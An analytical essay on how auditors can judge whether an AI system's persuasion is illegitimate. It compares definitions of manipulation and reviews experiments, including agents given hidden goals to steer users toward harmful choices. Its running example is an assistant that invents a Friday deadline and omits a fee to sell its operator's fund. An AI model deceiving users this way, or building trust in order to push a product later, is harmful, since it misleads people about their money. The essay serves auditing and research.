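Under the bypassing-reason criterion, persuasion is illegitimate if it changes someone's mind without engaging their own deliberation. The savings user's only answer to the assistant was "You know better than me." They didn't ask what the fund invests in, compare it with the bank or say why a 9% return mattered to them. This looks like a case of bypassed reason, though a saver who had thought hard about whom to trust could have given the same answer.

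### What counts as bypassing reason

An influence literally bypasses reason if it works without any input from the person's deliberation. The usual examples are hypnosis and subliminal advertising, though people greatly exaggerate how well either works. *Manipulation* (2025), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, opens with a more realistic case. In 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week to see whether their emotions would change. It showed some of them fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones, without giving them a reason to feel better or worse.

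The literal reading clearly separates manipulation from argument, but it misses nearly everything a chatbot might do wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that guilt trips, nagging and exaggeration don't completely bypass deliberation. The false Friday deadline doesn't either, so an auditor who applied the literal test would have to clear the assistant. The lie depends on the user's ability to reason from it, because deciding soon would be sensible if the offer really did close on Friday.

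The criterion becomes too broad if we reply by counting any non-rational influence as a bypass, even when the person also deliberates. Showing smokers graphic pictures of the effects of smoking may teach them nothing new, and dressing up for an interview is little evidence of what someone is like at work, but neither is obviously manipulative. If we then allow that some emotional appeals are rational, we still need a way to identify them, which the criterion was supposed to provide.

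#### Sunstein on insufficient reflection

In earlier work, Sunstein suggested that an influence is manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage" people's capacity for reflection. This makes bypassing a matter of degree, so a deadline that hurries someone can count even if it doesn't stop them from thinking.

Klenk shows that influence that leaves no time for reflection can be entirely innocent, as when a passenger shouts to warn a driver of an accident. Sunstein's defenders can answer that "sufficiently" depends on the situation, since an emergency calls for very little reflection and moving your savings calls for quite a lot. That seems right, but auditors would still have to decide how much reflection each decision calls for, and they could easily disagree. According to the encyclopedia, Sunstein doubts that anyone can define the everyday concept of manipulation precisely,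 and thinks an approximate definition is enough for regulating the worst cases.

#### Noggle on mistakes

The philosopher Robert Noggle, whose list of tactics Contro and colleagues used, looks at what the influence produces. In his 2025 book, also called *Manipulation*, he argues that all ordinary manipulation works by leading people into a mistake. His earlier account covered only faulty mental states: a false belief, too much attention to something minor, or an emotion that doesn't fit the situation. Even under that account, the false deadline is manipulative because it creates a false belief.

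Checking for false beliefs and misplaced emotions isn't enough to identify manipulation by pressure, because someone who gives in to nagging may have neither. In his newer account, Noggle argues that such a person acts akratically, meaning against their own better judgement, and that this is also a mistake. He concedes in his encyclopedia entry that this claim may not convince everyone. A parent might buy a nagging teenager a phone because a quiet evening is worth the money, and it is hard to say what mistake the parent has made. Noggle could reply that the parent has made a trade, in which case the teenager was annoying but not manipulative.

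Klenk raises a different problem for accounts that require an intention to trick. Software can test two versions of a web page and automatically keep the one that sells more, even if that version sells more by misleading people, which nobody intended. An auditor can avoid this problem by asking whether a message was likely to cause a mistake, regardless of intent.

#### Gorin on good arguments

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues that people can manipulate others using only good reasons. In one of his cases, a speaker plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. To win your trust, the speaker spends those months giving you sensible advice and sound arguments, but then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. The advice engaged your reason and didn't mislead you about its subject. Gorin thinks the speaker still manipulated you, and that you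 would be right to feel manipulated if you later read about the plot in the speaker's journal.

He explains that manipulators choose reasons for their effect rather than their quality, so they often use a bad reason that works well enough, but sometimes use a good one because it works better.

We could reply to this example that, since the lie never came, the speaker only planned to manipulate you and in the meantime gave you two months of good advice. We could also accept that the speaker did something wrong, but say that the wrong was in the concealed aim, which an auditor can look for separately. The second reply is more useful for an audit. Suppose an assistant gives someone excellent budgeting advice for a month so that they will trust it when it recommends the operator's fund. An auditor who checked only the quality of its arguments would find nothing wrong with that month of advice.

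The accounts give different verdicts on the savings conversation:

| Account | Question to ask about a message | The false Friday deadline | The true 9% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal bypass | Did it work without any deliberation? | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Sunstein | Did it leave enough room for reflection? | Probably not acceptable, because it hurries a decision that deserves time | Acceptable |
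| Noggle | Did it lead the user into a mistake? | Not acceptable, because it causes a false belief | Acceptable, unless the user takes it as a promise about future returns |
| Gorin | Did the speaker care whether it was a good reason? | Not acceptable | Possibly not acceptable, if the assistant used it only because it sells |

### What the user would have done otherwise

Except for the literal reading, these accounts all depend on how people respond to reasons. Saying that a user responded to the 9% return means that they would have answered differently if the return had been worse. A transcript doesn't show how they would have answered, because it records only what happened.

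Two savers could both read the assistant's message and reply "You know better than me," even though one would have refused if the fund had returned 1% a year and the other would have agreed to anything the assistant said with enough confidence. Their transcripts would be identical, so a reader could not tell which saver was which.

Rerunning the conversation with a simulated user doesn't help much, because it only shows how the simulation responds to a 1% return, which may differ from how this user would have responded. Old logs might be more useful. If the assistant quoted a return of 9% one year and 2% the next, and users agreed just as readily in both years, the figure probably did little to persuade them. But people who ask about a fund after a bad year may differ from those who ask after a good one. Even a comparison without this problem would only describe the fund's users in general,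 so it couldn't be used to tell the two savers apart.

### Testing groups of people

Psychologists deal with this by giving different arguments to different people. In a 1981 experiment, Richard Petty, John Cacioppo and a colleague had students listen to either strong or weak arguments for making final-year students sit a new exam. In each group, some students believed the exam would start the following year, when it would affect them, and others believed it was ten years off. Argument strength made a large difference to students who expected to take the exam. The others paid more attention to whether the source sounded expert.

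This work led to the elaboration likelihood model, according to which people weigh arguments closely when they are motivated and able to, and otherwise rely on simpler cues. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) describes one such cue, the number of arguments. Many arguments can look convincing to someone who isn't paying much attention, even if each is superficial. This could partly explain why AI systems that make many factual claims are so persuasive, although people who weigh each claim carefully would also be moved by many claims if they couldn't tell which were false.

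An auditor with a research budget could apply the same test to the fund's assistant:

sensitivity to reasons = average belief shift after strong arguments − average belief shift after weak arguments

Suppose users shift by an average of 15 points after strong arguments and 5 after weak ones. These averages could arise even if only half of the users respond to reasons. That half would move 20 points for strong arguments and none for weak ones, while the other half would move 10 points whatever they heard. We can't tell from the test which half the savings user belongs to.

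Petty and Cacioppo chose their strong arguments by trying them out on people and keeping those that prompted mostly favourable thoughts. A made-up statistic could easily pass that test, so this kind of experiment shows only whether people respond to reasons that seem good to them. For an audit, researchers would also have to vary whether the reasons were true.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied whether an AI system argued for the right or the wrong answer. Participants answered 30 difficult questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with the system. The researchers found only limited evidence that arguing for the right answer was an advantage, and the advantage appeared only when participants were already very confident in their own answer.

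The other participants may still have been reasoning. In a pilot study, people got only 47% of the questions right, so the wrong answers must have seemed plausible, and a fluent argument for a plausible answer can mislead even someone who is thinking hard. A listener who is insensitive to truth might not have deliberated, or might have deliberated with too little knowledge.

In another method, called thought-listing, people write down whatever went through their minds as they heard the message. Raters then sort the thoughts, for example into those about the arguments and those about the speaker. If the savings user wrote "9% is three times what my bank pays", that would suggest they had weighed the return, while "It seems very sure of itself" would suggest they hadn't. Thought-listing gives more direct evidence of one person's thinking than a group average can, but it depends on people remembering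 their thoughts and being willing to report them.

### Debunking conspiracy theories without facts

The most direct evidence on whether people respond to an AI system's reasons comes from follow-up work on DebunkBot, a chatbot that argues people out of conspiracy theories. The original 2024 study by Costello and colleagues found large effects that lasted at least two months, but did not establish why the chatbot worked. People might have been responding to the evidence, deferring to a machine they took to be neutral, or enjoying a patient conversation.

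Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, removed these possible causes one at a time. In their first experiment, 1,290 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory described it, explained why they found it convincing, and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then talked to GPT-4 under one of eight sets of conditions and gave a second rating. Two of the eight only altered how the researchers measured belief, and made no detectable difference. The results for the other six were:

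| Condition | What was different | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The AI argued against the theory with reasons and evidence | 10.9 |
| Just the facts | The AI's instructions were to inform, not to persuade | 11.6 |
| Concise | The AI wrote about half as many words | 13.8 |
| Debate | Participants expected a debate with the AI | 11.9 |
| Open aim | Participants knew that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
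| No facts | The AI had to persuade without evidence, counterargument or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the no-facts condition differed clearly from the baseline. After adjusting for people's starting beliefs, the gap was 7.2 points, with a 95% credible interval of 2.8 to 11.4 (the range that probably contains the true gap). Among people who started above the midpoint of the scale, 16.5% ended below it in the baseline condition, compared with 5.7% in the no-facts condition.

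The no-facts model still described participants' theories as false, then used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. Of its first messages, 91% included a request to think about people affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. It made an average of 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other conditions.

*Just the facts*, a 2025 preprint, reported the no-facts result as a null effect. In the newer analysis, the fall in belief is small but statistically significant. Some of the 3.8-point fall may not be due to persuasion, because in a second experiment belief also fell by 1.4 points among people who chatted about an unrelated topic.

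These results count against the idea that conspiracy believers don't respond to reasons, or that AI systems persuade mainly through charm. They also fit less well with the idea that people just add up arguments, since the concise model made about a third fewer claims and did at least as well. However, the first experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 6 or 7 points, so warmth or the number of arguments may still have a smaller effect.

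The no-facts condition is also limited because it compares evidence with no evidence. A better test of bypassing would compare strong arguments with weak ones, as Petty and Cacioppo did. The earlier experiments, in which models could invent evidence for conspiracy theories, suggest that people respond to apparent evidence but often can't tell whether it is good.

Persuasion can also work through reasoning when it offers no new facts. *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* (2024) reports that believers became less convinced after reflecting on the uncertainties in their beliefs, whether they did so with a chatbot or without one. They may have noticed a weakness in their own case, which is as good a reason to change one's mind as a new fact.

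#### How much is deference

Costello and colleagues also checked whether people were deferring to the AI. They pooled their second experiment with the two original ones (2,594 people) and found that each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale was associated with about 2 more points of belief change. Even people with fairly low trust moved by 10.7 points more than the control group, so deference seems to add to the effect without being necessary for it.

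In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested the same kind of conversation with 955 people. The effect was similar when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. That rules out a special reverence for machines as the explanation, but participants could still have been deferring, because people defer to human experts too.

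Participants who had changed their minds in the first experiment mostly credited the AI's facts and logic. Their answers are limited evidence of what changed their minds, because they were asked what they had found persuasive "about the AI's comments", which encourages people to name an argument. People are also good at coming up with reasons after the event. In an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. When asked why, they praised its quality, and none mentioned its position.

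### Signs in the user's messages

Few auditors can run experiments like these. What they do have is whatever the user wrote, and some replies are more informative than others:

| Sign | Example | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restating the reason | "So that's 9% against the 3% I get now." | The user took in the figure and did something with it | Whether it changed their mind or justified a choice they had already made |
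| Objecting | "Past returns don't guarantee anything." | The user has thought of a reason against the fund | Whether a bad answer would have satisfied them |
| Asking for the other side | "What's the catch?" | The user suspects they have heard only one side | Whether the answer would have made a difference |
| Deferring | "You know better than me." | The user is relying on the assistant's judgement | Whether they have good grounds for relying on it |
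| Polite assent | "OK, thanks." | Very little | Nearly everything |

A user's restatement is stronger evidence of reasoning if it contains something the assistant didn't say. The 3% in the first example must have come from the user, who has therefore made a comparison, whereas "So it's returned 9% a year" might only repeat what the assistant said.

Signs of reasoning in a transcript are much stronger evidence than their absence. In the second experiment by Costello and colleagues, some participants read a single tailored message from GPT-5.2 and could not reply. The message still had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation. If the evidence persuaded these participants, as the first experiment suggests, they weighed it without typing a word. An auditor who treated every "OK, thanks" as a sign of bypassed reason would therefore wrongly flag many people who didn't write out their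 reasoning.

Counting objections can also overstate deliberation, because some objections don't answer any particular argument. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) report from their own close reading of the original DebunkBot transcripts that some users who resisted were objecting to the chatbot's character rather than its evidence. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Another wrote, "I can't argue with a computer."

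Questioning a source can be reasonable. A user who wrote that they didn't accept official sources as proof of transparency was disputing whether the chatbot's evidence deserved any weight. It seems best to use separate labels for objections to an argument, to a source and to the chatbot itself.

Close reading can also reveal differences that don't show up in a survey. Among the users who said they weren't convinced, some were calm and others were furious. Wardle and colleagues worry that the conversation may have hardened the beliefs of some who resisted. They also noticed that the chatbot often used techniques from motivational interviewing, such as asking open questions and summarising what the user had said, without specific instructions to do so. This matters for the signs above because a chatbot that keeps summarising a user's reasons makes it easy for the user to repeat them. The article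 gives quotations rather than counts, so an auditor can't use it to judge how common any of this is.

#### Whether the assistant left room for reasoning

The auditor can learn more by reading the user's messages together with the assistant's replies:

1. Mark every question or objection from the user that bears on the decision.
2. Read the assistant's next message and label its response as answered, deflected or ignored.
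3. For each one deflected or ignored, check whether the assistant came back to it later.

If a user asks "What's the catch?" and the assistant replies "The offer closes on Friday", the auditor can mark the question as ignored without knowing anything about the fund. Judging whether an answer was accurate requires fact-checking. The check for ignored questions assesses the attempt to persuade rather than its effect on the user. It comes closest to Sunstein's version of the criterion, since someone whose questions go unanswered has less to reflect on. It can't find anything in the savings conversation because the user asked no questions after the first message.

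### When it is reasonable to defer

Most of what people know about medicine, law or investment comes from others. Klenk uses this to argue against the bypassing criterion, because we often accept what a credible source tells us without consciously working through it, and this is rarely manipulation. But relying on an expert can itself be a response to reasons, if the person has grounds for thinking the expert is competent and honest.

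The savings user may have had such grounds, since an assistant with access to the fund's records probably knows more about the fund than they do. But they could also have been tired of the subject, polite or sarcastic. Timestamps would help a little. The assistant's 28-word message takes about seven seconds to read, so a reply after two seconds would suggest that the user had barely looked at it. A reply after ten minutes could mean that the user thought carefully or was interrupted by a phone call. Developers can count deferential replies across huge numbers of logs, as Anthropic has done, but they can't tell from the count which users had good reason to trust the assistant and which had given up.

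Users may not be good at deciding when to trust an AI system. When Jones and colleagues told participants the correct answer after each conversation, participants went along with a consistently accurate model 67% of the time and a consistently inaccurate one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers concluded that the two models were equally persuasive. A saver may wait years for such feedback on advice about a fund, and even then a bad result could be due to bad luck.

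None of this makes the user's deference unreasonable at the time. They asked about their own money, and they couldn't tell from the assistant's reply that it was there to promote the fund. Anyone who defers to an adviser assumes that the adviser is trying to help, and the system's instructions show that this assumption was unsafe here. The auditor could therefore label the user's reply "defers, grounds unknown" and leave open whether the user's reason was bypassed, while still recording the concealed aim against the assistant.

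## Comparing the conversation with a neutral interlocutor

The savings user might have become more confident about the fund after talking to anyone who knew about its 9% return. The last of the four criteria allows for this, because it treats persuasion as illegitimate only if it moves people further than a conversation with someone who had no side to promote would. An auditor who uses it doesn't have to decide which mental shortcuts are errors or whether the user was reasoning, but does need belief ratings, which ordinary logs lack, and a defensible definition of "neutral".

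### A difference between two averages

The quantity to measure is:

extra shift = average belief shift after the real speaker − average belief shift after a neutral one

A single log doesn't show how the savings user's confidence would have changed in a conversation with a neutral interlocutor. Nobody can return the user to 40% confidence and have them talk to someone else. Sending them to a neutral assistant afterwards wouldn't work, because they have already heard about the Friday deadline. Comparing them with people who chose a neutral adviser wouldn't work either, because those people may have been more doubtful about the fund from the start.

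Randomisation solves this problem for groups. If a computer randomly assigns each new user to one of the two assistants, the two groups will be alike on average in age, wealth, caution and everything else, including things nobody measured. A difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must then come from the assistants.

Suppose 200 users talk to the fund's assistant and 200 to a neutral one, which gives the true return, mentions the yearly fee and sets no deadline. Confidence rises by an average of 22 points in the first group and 12 in the second, and the standard deviation of individual shifts is 22 in both. The extra shift is 10 points, and its uncertainty is:

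standard error = √(22² / 200 + 22² / 200) = 2.2

95% confidence interval = 10 ± 1.96 × 2.2 = 5.7 to 14.3

Smaller differences need far more people. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the formula is:

users per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / difference)²

The auditor needs about 76 users per arm to detect a 10-point difference, but about 1,900 to detect a 2-point difference. A subtle slant in a popular assistant could affect many people and still be too small for most trials to detect.

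Comparison with a neutral interlocutor can reveal influence that a before-and-after survey would miss. For example, if an assistant invents an exit penalty that stops users' confidence in a fund from falling, the survey would show no change, but confidence would fall in the neutral group. However, the average difference between the groups can hide opposite effects. If an assistant raises cautious users' confidence by 10 points and lowers confident users' by 10 points, relative to the neutral interlocutor, the average difference could be zero.

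This trial also raises an ethical problem, since it involves giving 200 people a deadline that the auditor knows is false. Researchers can use volunteers and imaginary money and explain the deception afterwards, but people may be less careful with money that isn't theirs.

### Why the trial can't divide one user's shift

The neutral group's 12-point shift is an average, and individuals vary widely around it, so subtracting it from the savings user's 30 points does not show that the other 18 were unfair. If the shifts follow a bell curve, about 21% of the neutral group would shift by 30 points or more, compared with 36% of those who talked to the fund's assistant, so the savings user's shift would not be unusual in either group.

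Real people may be even less like the average. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* sorted 84 people who had talked to GPT-5 into two clusters by how their beliefs moved during the conversation. One cluster of 44 people ended up only about 4 points closer to GPT-5's position, while the other 40 people ended up about 44 points closer. The overall average of about 23 points describes neither cluster well.

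Even for the group, the extra 10 points may not all be unfair, because the fund's assistant may also have explained the return more clearly, which is a fair way to persuade. Some effects also can't be divided between fair and unfair messages. Suppose the true return alone would have moved the savings user by 10 points, and the false deadline alone would have had no effect because a deadline matters only to someone who already wants to buy. Together they moved the user by 30 points. The other 20 points depend on both messages, so there is no correct way to assign them to one or the other.

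### Choosing the neutral comparison

The size of the extra shift depends on what the auditor compares the assistant with. These invented results all use the same 22-point shift after the fund's assistant:

| Neutral comparison | Average shift (points) | Extra shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A chat about travel | 1 | 21 |
| A fact sheet about the fund and the bank | 8 | 14 |
| An assistant with nothing to promote | 12 | 10 |
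| A day of discussion with other savers and competing experts | 5 | 17 |
| All the public information and plenty of time | −3 | 25 |

An unrelated chat is the easiest comparison to arrange, and Hackenburg and colleagues measured most of their effects against a group that had no persuasive conversation. The unrelated chat accounts for changes that come from answering the same question twice or from talking to a chatbot at all. But the 21 points include everything users learned about the fund, so an honest adviser would also score well above zero. This comparison therefore measures how persuasive a speaker is but not whether the persuasion was fair.

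A fact sheet gives people something relevant to learn. Google DeepMind used information cards for this in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), and *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) describes a particularly careful version. The researchers had three AI models restate the facts of a dilemma, then merged the results into one fixed text. Participants given this text read it in the same chat window as everyone else, but had no box to type in.

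A fact sheet is an imperfect comparison because people respond differently to reading and to talking. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, depending on the model. Some of the 14 points in the table could therefore come from the conversation itself rather than the deadline.

Using an assistant with no assigned stance as the comparison keeps the conversation format the same, but its responses may still favor one side. In *The AI's Poker Face*, 616 people in the UK rated whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Some then talked to a version of GPT-4o that had no assigned stance, and their opinions moved in the pro-feminist direction. GPT-4o was also more persuasive when the researchers told it to defend the pro-feminist stance than when they told it to defend the opposite one.

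An auditor who used that unassigned version as the neutral comparison would underestimate the effect of a pro-feminist speaker and overestimate that of an anti-feminist one. The study's control group recorded their own views aloud without talking to an AI, which controls for the effect of thinking about the subject. Without this group, the researchers couldn't have detected the unassigned version's lean.

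### A trial with a neutral agent

The experiment closest to the savings conversation is in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025). In it, 233 people faced imaginary decisions about purchases, such as which fitness tracker to buy, or about emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked with a version of GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

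The neutral agent had instructions to give unbiased help for the user's benefit. The manipulative agent had a hidden goal of steering the user to a particular harmful option, and a third agent had the same goal plus a list of psychological tactics.

| Change after the conversation | Neutral | Manipulative | Manipulative with tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
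| Purchases: switched to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: switched to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's summary gives different figures for switching to a harmful purchase, 35.8% with the neutral agent and 62.3% with the manipulative one. The rate with the manipulative agent is therefore either 33 or about 27 points higher, a large difference either way.

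The list of tactics made almost no difference to these rates. This suggests that a company needs no expertise in psychology to get this effect, and that instructing the agent to promote one option may be enough. It doesn't show that the tactics are harmless, since the agent without the list could still have used them. For purchases, 87% of participants still described the manipulative agent as helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one.

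Sabour and colleagues concede that their neutral agent may not have been truly neutral, citing participants who switched to harmful options after talking to it. Bias in the agent could explain those switches, but participants could also have changed their minds for unrelated reasons. We can't tell which from this trial because it had no group that skipped the conversation.

The neutral agent was also trying to do what was best for the user, which makes it more like a good adviser than a neutral party. Part of the gap between the agents therefore comes from good advice that the manipulative ones withheld. Comparing the savings assistant with a good adviser sets a higher standard than neutrality, but it may be fair in an audit because people who ask about their savings expect good advice.

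### Deliberative polls as a benchmark

Few people would accept an AI company's word that its assistant is neutral on political questions, so *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls, which don't involve AI, as its benchmark. In this method, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants discuss the issues in small groups, question competing experts and then take the survey again. People who disagree about the right answer may still agree that this is a fair way to change someone's mind.

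Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects including taxes, energy, voting and chatbots. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. About three quarters discussed the proposals, and the rest discussed travel. The models had no instructions to persuade anyone.

On a scale from 0 to 10, people's ratings of a proposal changed by an average of 0.94 points for general political issues and 1.30 for questions about chatbots. These averages ignore the direction of each change, so they include people who gave a slightly different answer the second time. The direction of the changes is more informative. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the AI conversations, and this association was statistically significant for both sets of questions. The researchers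 found no such association among people who had discussed travel.

The six models influenced participants to a similar degree, although participants enjoyed some more than others. Participants rated GPT-5 worse than the other models on most measures, but this made little difference to how their views changed. As in the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, users' satisfaction did not reliably indicate how the system had affected their choices.

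The match with the polls had one clear exception. The polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' average ratings by 0.31 points, but the AI conversations left it practically unchanged (+0.03). The overall spread of opinions grew by about 0.1 points after the AI conversations, though not significantly more than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, which a stranger from the other party is less likely to do, but they didn't test this.

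They also describe four limitations of the benchmark:

1. No process is free of bias, because experts still have to choose what goes into the briefing materials.
2. Deliberative polling comes out of Western liberal democracy, and all the data are from the United States.
3. Polls go out of date. The researchers left out immigration, for example, because the relevant information had changed too much.
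4. An AI system might sometimes influence people for the better in a way that a poll would not.

I think an auditor who relies on a correlation faces a more basic problem. If a model doubled every shift in the benchmark poll by exaggerating the evidence, the correlation would still be perfect. To apply the neutral-interlocutor criterion, the auditor would have to compare the sizes of the shifts as well as their directions. That is difficult here because a poll lasts much longer than a ten-minute chat, so we wouldn't expect the sizes to match even if the model were perfectly fair.

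Hewitt and colleagues don't recommend training models to match the polls, and they point out that similar shifts can have different causes. Their benchmark gives some evidence of a model's overall influence across 65 proposals, but it can't be used to flag a particular conversation. There is also no deliberative poll on whether to move savings into a particular fund.

### Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions

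In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, the philosopher Tarsney (2024) proposes a standard that could apply to any subject. A person is in "semi-ideal conditions" for a question if they have seen all the relevant information available and have had enough time to think, given how hard the question is. A statement is deceptive if it tends to move people's beliefs further from the ones they would endorse in those conditions, and manipulative if it tends to do the same to their choices.

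"Available" means available to humanity as a whole, for example on the public internet. The conditions are only semi-ideal because the person may still misunderstand the information or reason badly about it. Tarsney wants conditions that researchers could create, so that they can find out what people would believe under them without first deciding what it would be rational to believe. A standard based on what people *ought* to believe could justify hiding a vaccine's side effects from people who would overreact to them, and he doesn't want AI systems to make that kind of decision for people.

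The word "endorse" is also deliberate, because the criterion depends on what a fully informed person would advise their actual, less informed self to do. A saver who had read everything about the fund might be ready to decide at once, but they would still advise their actual self to read the list of charges first.

The savings user went from 40% to 70%, so the midpoint between the two ratings, 55%, decides which side of the definition they fall on:

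| Confidence the user would endorse in semi-ideal conditions | Distance before the conversation | Distance after | Did the conversation mislead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 5 points | 25 points | Yes |
| 55% | 15 points | 15 points | No |
| 60% | 20 points | 10 points | No |

The first row shows how the definition applies to overshooting. The user should have become slightly more confident, but the assistant made them much too confident.

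The last row shows a serious problem. An assistant can invent a deadline and still pass if the fund is a good choice, because the lie moved the user in the right direction. Tarsney could answer that the lie was deceptive about a different question, when the offer closes. That seems right, but it means an auditor has to apply the test to every question the conversation touched on. The definition also counts some honest mistakes as deception. An assistant that repeats a misprint from the fund's brochure is deceptive if the correct figure is publicly available, even if the assistant had no access to it. Tarsney accepts this because he cares about the effects on people and wants to avoid arguing about whether an AI system has intentions.

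Berger, in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, objects to leaving out the system's internal states. He argues that definitions like Tarsney's don't fit what most people mean by strategic deception, include simple cases that carry little danger, and give researchers little idea of what to look for inside a model. His alternative requires the deceiver to have something that works like a belief that the statement is false, and something that works like a desire for the listener to believe it. This may well be better for researchers who can examine a model's internals, but an auditor who has only logs can't apply it, so Tarsney's definition is more useful to them.

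To apply his version, Tarsney describes a test that compares what people believe at first, what they believe after hearing from the AI, and what they endorse in the closest researchers can get to semi-ideal conditions. He admits that this isn't realistic on a large scale, since testing a single model would take thousands of hours of human work. He suggests running the test once for each generation of AI and using the results to train systems that add missing context to what other models write.

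The approximation also raises the question of neutrality again. Nobody can read everything about investment funds, so someone has to choose which documents people see and in what order.

### Whether anyone can be neutral

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that no choice of this kind can be fully neutral. A moderate view is also a political position, and staying silent tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. AI systems also pick up biases from their training data and from the people who rate their answers. Because their answers vary at random, even a system that was neutral on average could be biased in a particular conversation.

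The point about silence also applies to savings. If an assistant declines to discuss the fund, the money stays where it is, which benefits the bank.

Fisher and colleagues also doubt that neutrality is always desirable. Giving every side equal space can mean including misinformation, for instance. But they follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, and describe eight ways to approximate it. Four of these concern a single answer, and an auditor could use each as the neutral comparison:

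| Technique | A possible reply to the savings user | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't advise you on that." | The user learns nothing and may be annoyed |
| Avoidance | "A fund pools money from many savers." | The fact chosen can sound like an endorsement |
| Reasonable pluralism | The case for the fund, for the bank and for paying off debts first | Someone has to decide which options are reasonable |
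| Output transparency | "I'd choose the fund, but I work for the company that runs it." | The label doesn't remove the slant |

Reasonable pluralism, which means presenting every reasonable view, seems to suit the savings trial best. It gives users something to think about without recommending an answer.

The other four techniques concern whole systems or the range of systems people use. One is to rely on a variety of models with different leanings, which suggests a way for an auditor to deal with the impossibility argument. Suppose the auditor uses three neutral assistants from different developers, and they shift users by 8, 12 and 16 points. If the fund's assistant shifts users by 14, 10 and 6 points more than these, critics can disagree about which of the three is neutral and still accept that the fund's assistant shifts users more than any of them. If the differences had been 14, 3 and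 −5, the auditor would have to report that the answer depends on which assistant is used for comparison.

Comparing assistants works only if their biases differ. Hewitt and colleagues found that six models from six developers influenced people in very similar ways, so three assistants that agree may share a bias. A fact sheet written by a consumer organisation would be a useful fourth comparison.

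### When moving people further is an improvement

The fourth limitation of *DeliberationBench* applies to every version of the criterion. Suppose again that the savings user had mentioned an overdraft costing 19% a year. A neutral assistant sets out the case for each option, and the user's confidence in the fund rises from 40% to 45%. A better adviser says that paying off the overdraft comes first, shows the arithmetic, and lowers the user's confidence to 10%. That is 35 points below the neutral benchmark, and an auditor who treated the gap as evidence of manipulation would penalise the better advice.

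Defenders of the criterion could reply that a properly neutral interlocutor would have mentioned the overdraft too. But then the standard depends mainly on the interlocutor being well informed and competent, and much less on it having no side to promote. Tarsney's version makes this explicit. Under his definition, the better adviser passes if the user would endorse paying off the overdraft first after reading everything and thinking it over.

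The criterion can also miss illegitimate persuasion. If the fund were so good that a neutral assistant would have raised people's confidence by the same 22 points, the fund's assistant would have produced no extra shift, even though it lied about the Friday deadline.

It therefore makes more sense to treat an extra shift as a reason to read the conversations than as proof of illegitimate persuasion. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large differences one at a time, and they consider a difference more worrying if it benefits the company that makes the model. An auditor could do the same with the savings trial. The case against the assistant there is strong because users moved 10 points further than they would have with a neutral assistant, the extra shift favours the operator's product, and the transcripts contain a false deadline and no mention of the fee.

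### Replaying the log with another model

Trials are slow. The simplest substitute that uses only existing logs is replay, in which the auditor gives the user's recorded messages to a neutral model and collects its answers.

This works for the first reply because the savings user's opening question didn't depend on anything the assistant had said, so the auditor can fairly ask how a neutral model would have answered it. If ten neutral models all mention the yearly fee, its absence from the real reply looks less like an accident. This is a practical version of a test Klenk suggests, which compares what a system wrote with what it would have written if it aimed to show people their reasons.

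Replaying the user's recorded messages to a neutral model stops working after the first reply that differs from the original. Suppose the neutral model replies, "When will you need the money?" The user's next recorded message is "You know better than me," which was a response to different words and doesn't answer the question. The user's later messages don't respond to the neutral model's replies either.

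In *TurnFlow*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models keep track of a user's changing requirements, with another model playing the user. To measure how much the user's messages affect the result, they took cases where one model passed and another failed, and gave the failing model the user messages from the successful conversation. The failing model passed in 46% of these cases. When passing models got the messages from a failed conversation, 54% of them failed. When models got messages from their own earlier runs, only 4% of the results changed.

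The recorded messages evidently contain traces of the assistant that prompted them. This would have been easy to miss, because in a separate comparison the overall pass rate was almost the same with replayed messages (35%) as with live ones (36.5%). The test measured task success with simulated users, so it doesn't show how large the distortion would be for persuasion. But replaying the savings logs would have the same weakness, and it wouldn't produce any belief ratings.

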